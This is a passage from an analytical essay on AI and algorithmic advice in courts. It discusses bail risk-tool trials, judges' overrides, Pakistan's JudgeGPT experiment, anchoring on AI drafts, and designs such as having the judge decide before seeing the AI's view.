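A county that worries more about crime than about needless bail might still prefer a harsh tool, so the researchers varied how bad they considered a needless cash bail compared with a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the judge clearly did better than the tool if a needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent crime the figure was 0.35, so the judge clearly did better even if a mistaken release was nearly three times as bad as a needless bail. Below these levels neither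 was clearly better, so the tool did not clearly beat the judge at any weighting they tried.

The researchers also had Llama 3, a large language model, decide each case from the facts the PSA uses. It would also have imposed far more needless cash bail than the judge did. But Llama 3 is now an old model, and it received only twelve facts about each defendant, while the judge had the police officer's account and heard the lawyers.

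This difference in information may explain much of the judge's advantage over both systems. A judge can improve on a tool that uses only a defendant's record by noticing, for example, that he has a steady job and a sick mother at home. An AI that writes a provisional vote reads the same file as the judge, so the judge would have less extra information to correct it with.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for when the judge should see the recommendation. Their best rule was to show it only for the small minority of defendants who had both fairly high scores and a warning about violence. This would have cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

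### The results of the whole trial

The 1,891 cases were only about 40% of those in the trial, which continued until the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) summarises the results for all the cases in the trial. It refers to several commissioners, the judicial officers who run these hearings, so more than one may have taken part by the end.

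The commissioners moved modestly but significantly towards the tool's recommendations. The shift was clearest among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime. The share of them given a signature bond fell from 58% without the printout to 45% with it, while the share given low cash bail ($500 or less) rose from 19% to 30%. The share given high cash bail hardly changed. The commissioners seem to have used the score as a reason to be a little more cautious, not to choose the harshest option.

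When the commissioner had the printout, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer had it too, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments. A score of 5 gives a prosecutor a reason to ask for bail and a defence lawyer a reason to concede a small amount. The trial measured the effect of giving the printout to all three, and a provisional vote that only the judge sees might work differently.

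About the same share of defendants committed a new crime in cases with the printout (28%) as in cases without it (27%). Missed court dates, violent crime, time in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the tool was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only somewhat more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would get into trouble on a signature bond but not, for example, on low cash bail. If so, even a perfect recommendation could have prevented very little crime, because the choice of bail didn't affect whether the other 95% got into trouble.

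So a court cannot tell from crime figures whether a tool influences its judges. In Dane County, the tool changed some people's bail without any visible effect on crime. A defendant could have had to pay $500 because of his score.

The county ended randomization four years before the final summary of these results. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a memo to court officials, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the assessment for eligible defendants in custody.

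### Virginia and other courts

Most courts adopt a tool without a trial, so researchers have to compare decisions before and after, or courts with and without it. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 studies of this kind. According to *Man and Machine*, they found lower rates of both incarceration and reoffending after courts introduced risk assessment tools, with odds ratios of 0.63 and 0.85. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event with and without the tool. If 40 of every 100 defendants would have been locked up without the tool, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 0.63 lowers them to

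0.67 × 0.63 ≈ 0.42

which is about 30 in every 100. The same sum for reoffending, starting from 30 in every 100, gives about 27.

*Man and Machine* calls these reductions small, but ten fewer people locked up out of every forty would matter a great deal if the tool had caused it. The studies don't establish that it did. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. A county often buys a risk tool because it already wants to jail fewer people, and in the same year it may introduce text reminders for court dates or instruct prosecutors to ask for less bail. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of these other changes.

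Virginia's tool had the narrower purpose of identifying low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges often declined to follow it. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while black defendants tended to receive longer ones. The judges may have relied on legitimate information in some of these cases and on prejudice in others. *Man and Machine* gives bias against black defendants as a possible explanation for the racial difference.

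Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if judges had always accepted the recommendation to divert. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly. That is close to what the legislature wanted. They assumed that the people judges imprisoned would otherwise have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If the judges had noticed something worrying that the tool had missed, reoffending would have risen by more than the estimate.

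The influence of Virginia's tool also declined over time. Many lawyers fear the opposite, that judges will check a machine less as it becomes familiar. Virginia's judges may have learned where the tool went wrong, its novelty may have worn off, or they may never have wanted to sentence based on risk scores. Whatever the reason, a court can't assume that an AI system's first-year effect will last.

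### When is it right to override?

A high override rate is reassuring only if judges override mistaken recommendations. Suppose that a tool is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and two judges each override it 30 times. The first overrides exactly the 30 mistakes and so makes no errors. The second chooses 30 cases at random. On average, she corrects nine mistakes, misses 21 and reverses 21 correct recommendations. She therefore makes 42 errors, 12 more than if she had always followed the tool.

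Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied which judges make better decisions by overriding a bail tool. They relied on the random assignment of cases to judges, and they trained models to predict each judge's decisions. According to *Man and Machine*, some of the 62 judges outperformed the tool. To find out how, the researchers collected more details from the case reports, such as the defendant's address and any aggravating circumstances.

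The successful judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people who lived in another state, although an out-of-state address did not predict trouble particularly well. Both groups looked beyond the score, but at different factors. With so few judges, the finding is only suggestive. Still, if a court's judges keep overriding an AI for the same reason, the court can check whether that reason is a good one.

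Research on unaided judges suggests that many overrides will be poor. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on bail cases and found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, as they tended to release risky defendants if the charge was minor and treat safe ones as dangerous if it was serious. In simulations, following the model could reduce crime, measured mostly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%.

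A model that imitated the judges also did better than the judges. It used no information that they lacked, but it applied their usual approach consistently, unaffected by a defendant's manner or by tiredness at the end of the day. This supports the consistency argument for a provisional vote.

Ashesh Rambachan (2024) used the same data but made weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing human decisions where such mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether replacing every decision did so depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

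Kleinberg's results seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the judge, but the two tools were very different. Kleinberg's model learned complex rules from the data, while the PSA adds up points. The comparisons also differ in what counts as an error and in how researchers fill in the outcomes they can't see. Whether a judge should override the tool therefore depends on both the tool and the judge, and a general rule about how often to override would be of little use.

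The Dane County judge was not obviously good at choosing which recommendations to reject. Ben-Michael and colleagues grouped the cases by what the tool recommended and compared the judge's correct departures from the recommendation with and without the printout. They again found no significant improvement when the judge had the printout.

### Small averages and close cases

Apart from modest effects on judges' decisions, *Man and Machine* reports no sign that judges rely too much on risk tools. The laboratory experiments it cites also suggest that people don't rely too much on algorithms. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, participants who received advice predicted better than those who had none but worse than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better to rely on it more.

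But even if the average effect is small, the effect on some defendants can be large. Suppose that 1,000 people appear before a judge. In 900 cases the answer is clear, and she releases 600 of those people whatever the tool recommends. In the other 100 cases, which are close, she would release 40 people without advice and 60 with a recommendation to release. The recommendation raises total releases from 640 to 660, or from 64% to 66%, but it raises releases in the close cases by half.

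A trial the size of the Dane County interim analysis would probably miss an influence confined to close cases, because its margin of error for a release rate is about 4 points. Researchers would have to identify those cases and study them separately. The final Dane County results suggest how much larger a change can be within one group. The share of signature bonds fell by 13 points among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, far more than any change in the interim totals. Courts most need judges in close cases, so an influence confined to them would be more worrying than the average suggests.

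A recommendation might have more effect in close cases partly because it protects the judge. If she releases a man who then attacks someone, she can point out that the official tool recommended release. If she had overridden a recommendation to detain him, the newspapers would probably mention it. She may therefore follow the tool to protect herself, without believing that it is right. A more accurate tool or a better explanation of its scores would do little to reduce this kind of deference.

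If judges want this kind of cover, a recommendation to release should influence them more than a recommendation to detain, since the mistake that attracts blame is usually a release. The Dane County interim counts point slightly in that direction. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the printout reduced the judge's disagreements by

(14.9 − 11.4) / 14.9 ≈ 23%

and when it recommended cash bail, by

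(56.7 − 48.4) / 56.7 ≈ 15%

The gap could easily be due to chance, and the judge may have had other reasons for accepting lenient advice more readily. A provisional vote might protect a judge from criticism better than a score does, because it comes with a written justification that the judge can adopt.

### Does the trial itself change the judge?

Researchers usually treat a judge's readiness to follow a tool as fixed, or as dependent on what else she knows about the case. According to Raji and Liu, Albright's 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky makes this kind of assumption. They argue that the design of an experiment can also make a judge more or less likely to follow the tool.

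The design of an experiment could affect how judges respond to risk scores in three ways. A judge who sees the tool in only some cases may ignore it so as to treat all her defendants alike. A judge who receives too many high-risk warnings may stop responding to them, because a court has limited room to act on them. A judge who learns that the tool has made mistakes may lose confidence in it. The people running the experiment influence all of these responses when they decide how many cases get a printout of the score, what score triggers a warning, and which tool to test.

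The first possibility could make a trial seriously misleading. In a simple version of Raji and Liu's model, the judge follows the tool only if it appears in more than a certain share of her cases. Suppose that share is 60%. In a trial that provides the printout in half her cases, she never follows it, and the researchers report that the tool has no effect. If the county then introduces the tool in every case, she follows it every time.

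The Dane County judge was less extreme than that, since agreement with the tool did rise when the judge had the printout. But the rise might have been larger if the printout had come with every case. The trial may also have understated the tool's influence because a judge who reads hundreds of printouts may learn which facts produce a high score and apply the same pattern to defendants who have no printout. Decisions in both groups would then agree with the tool more often, and the difference between the groups would shrink.

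Imai and colleagues considered such spillovers. They used only each defendant's first case and report evidence that the printout in one case did not affect decisions in others. But this evidence can't show how a judge would behave with a printout in every case, because the share of cases that had one stayed at about half throughout the trial.

Raji and Liu drew the three patterns from research in psychology and other fields, then used the Dane County data to simulate how different designs would change the judge's decisions and the measured effect. The simulation shows how far the results could move if the assumptions are right, but it does not show that real judges behave as the models predict. To test the assumptions, a court would have to give some judges the tool in a quarter of their cases, others in half and others in all. That would take many more judges than Dane County had.

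The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from the United States and from a few tools. American bail judges decide quickly at short hearings, many are elected, and the law often requires them to consider a small number of risks. Their position is very different from that of an arbitrator who has spent a week studying the file in a construction dispute, or a career judge in a country where judges are not elected.

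## What changes when the AI supplies written reasons?

A provisional vote gives a judge written reasons for a decision, whereas a risk score gives her only a number and leaves her to justify the decision herself. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues suggest in *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024) that risk scores may have had so little effect in criminal courts partly because they offer only a single figure. If that is right, the small average effects of risk scores may understate the effect of a reasoned draft, for better or worse.

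### Two predictions

Supporters expect written reasons to make mistakes easier to catch. In the factory owner's case, a judge who sees only the figure of 700,000 can't tell where it came from. If the draft says that 120,000 of it is for lost orders, she knows to open the sales ledger and will see the cancellations.

Critics expect the AI's reasons to replace the judge's own analysis. A judge who has to write the reasons herself sometimes finds that she can't justify the result she first favoured, and changes her mind. She may lose that check if the AI gives her well-written reasons. A draft also contains only what the software selected as relevant. If it leaves out an email in which one party agreed to a later delivery date, the judge can't tell from the draft that the email is missing.

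Both predictions could be right at once. Suppose that 20 of 100 provisional votes are wrong. When the judge receives bare outcomes, she works through 60 of the cases herself, chosen at random, and catches every mistake in them. That leaves

20 × 0.4 = 8

wrong decisions. When she receives reasons as well, she works through only 20 cases in full and just reads the draft in the other 80. If reading a draft exposes half of the mistakes, she is left with

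20 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8

wrong decisions, so the reasons have made no difference. If reading exposes three-quarters of the mistakes, only 4 remain, and if it exposes a quarter, 12 remain. The dispute is therefore about how much of their own analysis judges would give up, and how many mistakes they would notice just by reading.

Readers sometimes miss mistakes that are easy to check. In 2025, two US federal judges, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, removed invented citations from rulings they had issued based on AI-assisted drafts. Invented citations are among the easiest legal errors to catch, since anyone who looks up the case will find that it doesn't exist. The two rulings show that review can fail, but not how often, because there is no count of the drafts that judges corrected before signing.

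### A trial with 1,559 judges

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report what they call the first large field experiment with generative AI in a national justice system. Working with Pakistan's judiciary, they built JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial judges. Pakistan has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, so tools that save time would clearly be useful to its courts.

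JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and passes the ten most relevant extracts to the model. The model writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the extracts. Its hidden instructions describe a legal assistant that helps with tasks such as research, summaries, drafting and translation. Nothing in them directs the model to propose an outcome.

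The 1,559 judges were volunteers from 118 district courts and made up about half of the country's trial judges. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | March 2024 (487 judges), September 2024 (492), February 2025 (218) |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
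| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening classes over three weeks. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The general course covered legal search tools, machine learning and bias in AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT. The control group took this general course, so the researchers could separate the effect of the tool from the effect of attending technology classes.

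Judges who got access without the targeted course used the AI fairly little. Forty weeks after getting access, those with general training had sent fewer than 50 prompts each on average, compared with more than 200 for those with targeted training. In the control group, about 55% of the judges who answered the later survey said they often used generative AI in their work, presumably ordinary chatbots. Differences between the groups may therefore understate the gap between a court that uses AI and one that doesn't.

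### Did the courts resolve more cases?

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues calculated the share of each district's judges who were assigned to the targeted course in March 2024. They then tested whether resolved cases increased more in districts with a larger share, comparing 2024 with 2021 to 2023.

They estimate that raising the share from zero to 100% would add about 9,239 resolved cases a year. In the median district the share was about 20%, which gives

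0.2 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848

additional cases. The average district resolved about 29,200 cases a year, so this is an increase of 6.3%. The judges didn't report longer hours or a heavier workload. The researchers also calculate that the courts saved about $38.50 for every dollar they spent on JudgeGPT, but that figure depends on the estimate of additional cases.

The estimate is less secure than the size of the trial suggests. The control group can't contribute to it, because its course began in February 2025 and the court records end in December 2024. Districts differ in how many judges took part in the first wave, which depends on both chance and the number of volunteers. A district with many volunteers may have an energetic senior judge who is clearing the backlog in other ways too. Mehmood and colleagues reply that, beforehand, caseload and staffing did not differ noticeably between districts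 with more trained judges and the others, and that the gap appeared only in 2024.

But 2024 was an unusual year. Pakistan's courts closed almost 5 million cases, up from 3.3 million. The method removes the average national increase, but if the surge happened to be stronger in districts with many trained judges, some of it would look like an effect of JudgeGPT. The researchers adjusted for the number of judges in each district and still found the effect. Using the number of trained judges instead of their share also gave a positive but less precise result.

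The estimate also implies a very large effect per judge. An average district has about 20 judges, so a share of 20% is about four people. If they accounted for all the additional cases, each of them resolved

1,848 / 4 ≈ 460

more cases in a year. Judges in the trial reported deciding about 120 cases a month, so this is nearly four months' extra work from each of them. It is also about two additional cases for every prompt they had sent after 40 weeks. One good template can speed up many routine orders, and trained judges may have helped their colleagues, but it is hard to believe that the chatbot did all of this.

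The paper's summary statistics also list a maximum of 48 for the share of a court's judges who were trained. A share can't be more than 1, so either the table or the variable itself contains a mistake. The 6.3% figure is encouraging, but a court shouldn't base its budget on it yet.

### Appeals and the quality of judgments

Faster decisions could be worse decisions, so Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals. On average there were about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases. At the median share of trained judges, the estimated change is

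0.2 × (−0.846) ≈ −0.17

appeals per 1,000, or slightly less than 1% of the usual rate. The fall does not survive the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes at once, so it is safer to say that appeals did not noticeably rise.

These are appeals to another judge in the same district court, who may also have been using JudgeGPT. The researchers can't yet report how often higher courts reversed the judgments, because appeals in Pakistan can take years.

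Even complete figures on appeals would reveal little about judges' independence. Suppose two judges each reject a tenant's claim, one after studying the file for a day and the other by signing an AI's draft after reading the first page. The tenants see only the judgments, so if the reasons look equally good, they are equally likely to appeal. A fluent draft might even convince a losing tenant that an appeal is hopeless, which would lower the appeal rate even though the judge had done less of the thinking.

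The researchers also collected about 4,000 judgments that participants had written before and after their courses, although the main comparisons include only 191 to 259 judges. Detection software classed about 15% of the control group's text as AI-written. The share was about 9 percentage points higher for judges with targeted training and 28 points higher for those with general training, but the second estimate is very uncertain. Judgments did not noticeably change in length or become harder to read. A separate analysis of 487 judges found no sign that access to JudgeGPT increased gender or religious bias in their writing.

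To assess quality, a GPT model compared earlier and later judgments by the same judge without being told which came first. It preferred the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training, against 42% in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers each rated 90 pairs. They agreed with the model about which judgment was better 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%). But the gap between the groups could be due to chance. The judges also submitted the judgments themselves, and may have chosen ones they were proud of.

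The criteria included clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. A draft could score well on these by reaching a better decision or by expressing the same decision in better prose. Critics of provisional votes worry about the second kind of draft, because a judge who finds it well organised and well argued may see no reason to reopen the file.

According to an appendix to the paper, giving judges AI without training may lower the quality of their judgments, but the estimates don't show a decline. Judges with general training had a higher quality score than the control group, though so few of them submitted judgments that this is weak evidence.

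### What the judges asked for

In the trial, the researchers randomised access to JudgeGPT, a research and drafting assistant, and judges chose when to use it and for what. JudgeGPT did not routinely propose an outcome before the judge decided, so the trial did not test a provisional vote. The researchers also have no record of what each judge would have decided without the software. The trial therefore can't show whether JudgeGPT changed who won.

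In the chat logs, some judges did ask for something very like a provisional vote. One described two brothers' dispute over a business that one of them had taken over after their father's death, and asked "what should be the fate of case?" Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. Mehmood and colleagues sorted the conversations of 805 judges by task. The average judge asked how to rule in a particular case in 7.8% of conversations. Half of the judges did so in fewer than 1% of theirs, so a minority must account for most of these requests.

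The researchers also sorted conversations by how much work the judge handed over. In about 18% of the average judge's conversations, the judge asked JudgeGPT to decide the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion, with little guidance beyond the facts. In another 17%, the judge had already settled the result and wanted the text produced or edited. One judge, for instance, asked JudgeGPT to rewrite an order in light of a named precedent, emphasising a cut-off date and explaining that the court could not hear the suit. The AI wrote the reasons there too, but the judge had chosen the outcome and the main argument.

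More than half of the conversations only sought information, but information can decide a case. One judge asked whether a plaintiff has to appear in person when filing a family suit. If the plaintiff in that judge's case had not appeared in person, a wrong answer could have ended her case even if nobody had asked the software who should win.

The targeted course led judges to use JudgeGPT more for improving their own text and summarising documents than judges who took the general course did. They used it less for open legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers. They also seem to have been more likely to decide first and then give JudgeGPT a specific task. According to the paper's introduction, training also moved judges away from generating whole texts, but the detailed results put more emphasis on the fall in open questions. A few evening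 classes may be enough to change what judges ask JudgeGPT to do, at least among volunteers.

The logs record what judges requested but not how they used the answers. The judge in the brothers' case may have adopted the reply, rejected it or used it to test a view already formed. Researchers could learn more by comparing such replies with the final judgments, but this would be slow in Pakistan, where courts don't systematically digitise lower-court judgments.

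### Pointing to the evidence or summarising it

AI can also help a lawyer read a document without drafting any reasons. Nielsen and colleagues had 206 law students review complaints, the documents plaintiffs file to start a lawsuit, by finding particular passages and judging the complaint's quality. Some students got AI highlighting in the text, some got a one-sentence AI summary, some got both, and the rest had no help.

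Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. The summaries made no difference to speed or quality. Students who had both were faster than those without help, but slower than those who had only the highlighting. This may be because highlighting takes readers straight to the relevant words, while a summary adds text to read and compare with the original.

In an earlier study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints for mistakes. The average review fell from 148 seconds to 83 when highlighting showed which words had most influenced the model. Highlighting words that appeared in both the complaint and the summary saved no time. The employees also said that the highlighting that saved time made them trust the summaries more.

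These results offer some support for a provisional vote that links each reason to the page it relies on, because the judge could check each reason more quickly. But faster checking may not be more accurate, and a study of two people is too small to show that they missed no more mistakes. Highlighting also wouldn't help the judge notice evidence the model left out, such as the email about the later delivery date.

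The law students weren't deciding who should win, and a one-sentence summary is far less persuasive than a full draft judgment. Two of the four researchers work for Thomson Reuters Labs, and a firm that was already using the model commercially gave them access to it. Still, the experiment suggests that different kinds of AI assistance should be assessed separately. Two outputs about the same document had quite different effects, so a court that likes its AI summaries can't infer that it will like AI reasons.

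### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

Recent experiments suggest that people don't discount a machine's advice much, at least compared with advice from other people. If they did, an AI's written reasons would have less influence.

In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) tested this with members of the Japanese public. In Japan's serious criminal trials, ordinary citizens sit with professional judges and help decide the verdict and the sentence. The participants, 1,735 in one experiment and 1,731 in another, read about a killing and chose between prison and a suspended sentence on an eight-point scale. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband in his sleep. Some participants read that he had regularly beaten her, and others read that he was chronically ill and she was fed up with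 him. In the other experiment, a man had killed his mother, who had terminal cancer.

Every participant learned the opinions of both an experienced judge and an AI, and the two always disagreed. For half the participants, the judge favoured prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and for the other half it was the reverse. The researchers expected people to side with the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, because these seem to call for human understanding. They found no preference for either adviser. Participants were more lenient when there were mitigating circumstances, whichever adviser had recommended leniency.

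This result could mean that participants gave the AI as much weight as the judge, or that they ignored both. Either way, swapping the two opinions would leave the average sentence unchanged. The first experiment had no group that saw only one opinion or none, so it can't show whether the AI influenced anyone. Watamura and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on a robbery and killing in which participants followed sentencing requests from both experts and an AI, but followed the experts more when the request was for a heavier sentence.

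Professionals appear no more hostile to machine advice than the public. For *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law or policing. The survey ran in October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Most respondents were lawyers, law students, paralegals or people in law enforcement. Only 2.8%, or about 29 people, were judges. Each respondent took part in three experiments.

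In one experiment, respondents read short profiles of defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers said that this second estimate came from an experienced judge, an algorithm or a survey of people like the respondent, but it was the same whichever source they named. They calculated the weight respondents gave this advice from how far they moved toward it. In 79% of cases respondents gave the advice less than half weight, whatever its source. They gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. On a simpler measure of how close the final answers were to the advice, the algorithm's small lead over the judge could have been due to chance.

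In another experiment, respondents said whether they would issue a warrant to search a suspect's home. An anonymous informant, an eyewitness or a facial recognition program had identified the suspect with 75% confidence. Support for the warrant was almost the same with the eyewitness as with the program, and about 5% higher with either than with the informant.

The sentencing experiment is the closest to a provisional vote, because it concerned what the court should do. A man with no criminal record had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. Guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser called him low-risk and recommended two years. Respondents stayed closer to the recommendation when it came from a prosecutor or a probation officer than when it came from a judge or an algorithm, and there was little difference between those last two. A prosecutor who asks for two years when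 the guidelines start at five is arguing against her own side, which may make her advice more convincing. Every respondent saw a recommendation, so this experiment too compares advisers without showing how far any of them shifted the sentence.

Respondents' stated opinions of algorithms poorly predicted how they used them. One wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors", yet changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Another wrote that algorithms are good, but gave the algorithm's forecasts no weight. A court that asks its judges whether they trust an AI may therefore learn little about how they will use it.

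In these experiments the machine's advice was a number or a single sentence, so they can't show what reasons would add. Testing that would require giving some people the bare recommendation and others the same recommendation with reasons. But the respondents' comments offer a clue. Many who distrusted the algorithm objected that they didn't know how it worked or what data it used. One said, "I have no idea what it's calculating." A provisional vote comes with reasons that any lawyer can follow, so a judge who reads them might drop that objection. But as Posner warned, the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, so she could still not know how the software reached it.

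## Can the order of work or the design of the tool reduce anchoring?

The most direct safeguard against anchoring is a human-first order, in which the judge records her own view of a case before she sees the AI's. Two research teams compared this order with the reverse, one using lay people and the other student teachers. Both found that people judge better before they have seen an AI's mistake, but they disagree about whether the benefit lasts once people see it.

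### Judging before seeing the vote

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 lay people in Spain judge three criminal cases. For each case, participants read seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence, then rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each case, correctly in the first two and wrongly in the third. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgement, and the other half did so afterwards.

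In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first were right before they saw the AI's rating, but only 43% were right afterwards. Of the 74 people in this group, 32 ended with the right answer and only 10 with the AI's. The other 32 must have chosen "medium", and many of them seem to have compromised between the evidence and the AI's rating.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine easier cases, and the AI was wrong in three of them. Again, judging before seeing the AI's rating led to better first judgements but made no clear difference to the answers people gave when they could see the rating.

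Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a more encouraging result. Student teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. The AI gave a written recommendation with an argument, which is closer to a provisional vote than a one-line rating is. Half of the recommendations contained a deliberate mistake. The student teachers who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice still did better in their final answers.

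| Result when the AI was wrong | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| Three criminal cases: right when judging without the AI's rating on screen | 37% | 66% |
| Three criminal cases: right when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34% | 43% |
| Nine criminal cases: right about all three AI errors when confirming or changing | 30% | 31% |
| Classroom scenarios: right final plan and reason | 37% | 54% |
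| Classroom scenarios: copied the wrong recommendation in full | 47% | 26% |

The way participants gave their final answers may explain the difference. In the last step, the Spanish participants who judged first saw the AI's rating and chose whether to confirm or modify it, so the AI's rating became their starting point. The student teachers entered a new answer. If that is the reason, a judge who has read the provisional vote should revise her own note instead of editing the AI's draft. But the two studies differ in many other ways, and neither tested this explanation.

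Judging first could also do harm, because a judge who has committed herself on paper may dismiss good advice. In Yan's experiment, 65.2% of the people who judged first were right when the recommendation was sound, compared with 66.2% of those who saw it first. Set against a gain of 16.2 points when the recommendation was wrong, a loss of 1 point is small. If the AI is wrong in a share p of cases, the gain and the loss balance when

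16.2 × p = 1.0 × (1 − p)

p = 1.0 / 17.2 ≈ 0.06

so the human-first order would pay off for any AI that is wrong more than about 6% of the time. The loss is uncertain, though. Yan's margin of error leaves room for a loss of 10 points, which would raise the threshold to 10 / 26.2, or 38%. Yan also did not register the analysis plan in advance.

People who record their own view first can still be influenced by the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists who made their own estimates before seeing an AI's gave its advice an average weight of 0.51. That weight would suit a single expert with an equally good and independent adviser. On a panel of three, where the AI's figure is a fourth opinion and the best weight for each member is 1/4, it would be about twice as high as it should be. Calculating this weight requires the first estimates, so a court that has its judges record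 their views first at least gains a way to measure the AI's influence.

A court could go further and keep the two views apart. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the human should judge, the AI should then check for possible errors, and a third party should have the last word where they differ. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise favours combining independent human and AI decisions over showing people the AI's advice. Suppose that a judge, an AI and a second judge are each right in 80% of cases, independently of one another. The judge and the AI agree on the right answer in 64% of cases and differ in 32%. If the second judge, who hasn't seen either answer, decides those, the court is right in

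0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.896

or about 90% of cases. It also needs a second judge in nearly a third of them, so this arrangement buys accuracy with time instead of saving time.

### Making the reader slow down

Answering first is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance and make the user think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

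Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some people saw these at once. Others first had to give their own answer, click a button, or wait 30 seconds.

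When the AI was wrong, people with no AI still found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the suggestion at once found it only 8% of the time, and people with one of the slower designs 27%. The slower designs therefore recovered

(27 − 8) / (49 − 8) ≈ 46%

of the accuracy that the bad suggestion had cost. They did so without lowering accuracy overall, which was 57% with the slower designs, 56% with immediate suggestions and 42% with no AI. Participants did find the slower designs more complex. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a short wait.

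A 30-second pause would make little difference to a judge with a 400-page file. The legal equivalent might be a box where she must name the document that counts most strongly against the proposed result before she can edit the draft. That would take a few minutes if she had read the file, and much longer if she hadn't. Under pressure, she might type a few words to get past it. In the nearest test on real judges, asking the administrative law judges in the television experiment to explain their awards did not reduce anchoring. But those judges were explaining a figure they had already chosen, whereas a judge filling in the box would have to find evidence against the AI's proposed result.

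Software could also offer advice only when it is likely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested such a system in a large experiment and found that it worked better than constant advice. For bail decisions, a court could train such a system on what happened to released defendants. Training one for contract disputes seems harder, because nobody records which judgments were wrong. A judge who knows how the system works may also take the absence of advice as approval of the decision she was about to make.

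### Warnings

Warnings are easy to add, and courts already use them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allows judges to see machine advice only with cautions about its limits. In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested these cautions on 878 Americans who had served on juries, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The cautions changed people's confidence and their estimates of the risk that a defendant would reoffend, but not their decisions about bail. Simpler language did not help, and neither did telling people how inaccurate the predictions were.

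The researchers then strengthened the warnings with striking graphics, told participants how well they were doing and paid them for correct answers. People followed the advice less, but they rejected it more often when it was closer to the truth. Such a warning lowers trust in good and bad recommendations alike, while a judge needs help telling them apart.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warnings helped in an invented medical task. Participants judged whether tissue samples had more dark or light cells, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. People told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its mistakes than people told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But people who used the AI with a warning still made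 more errors than people who worked without the AI.

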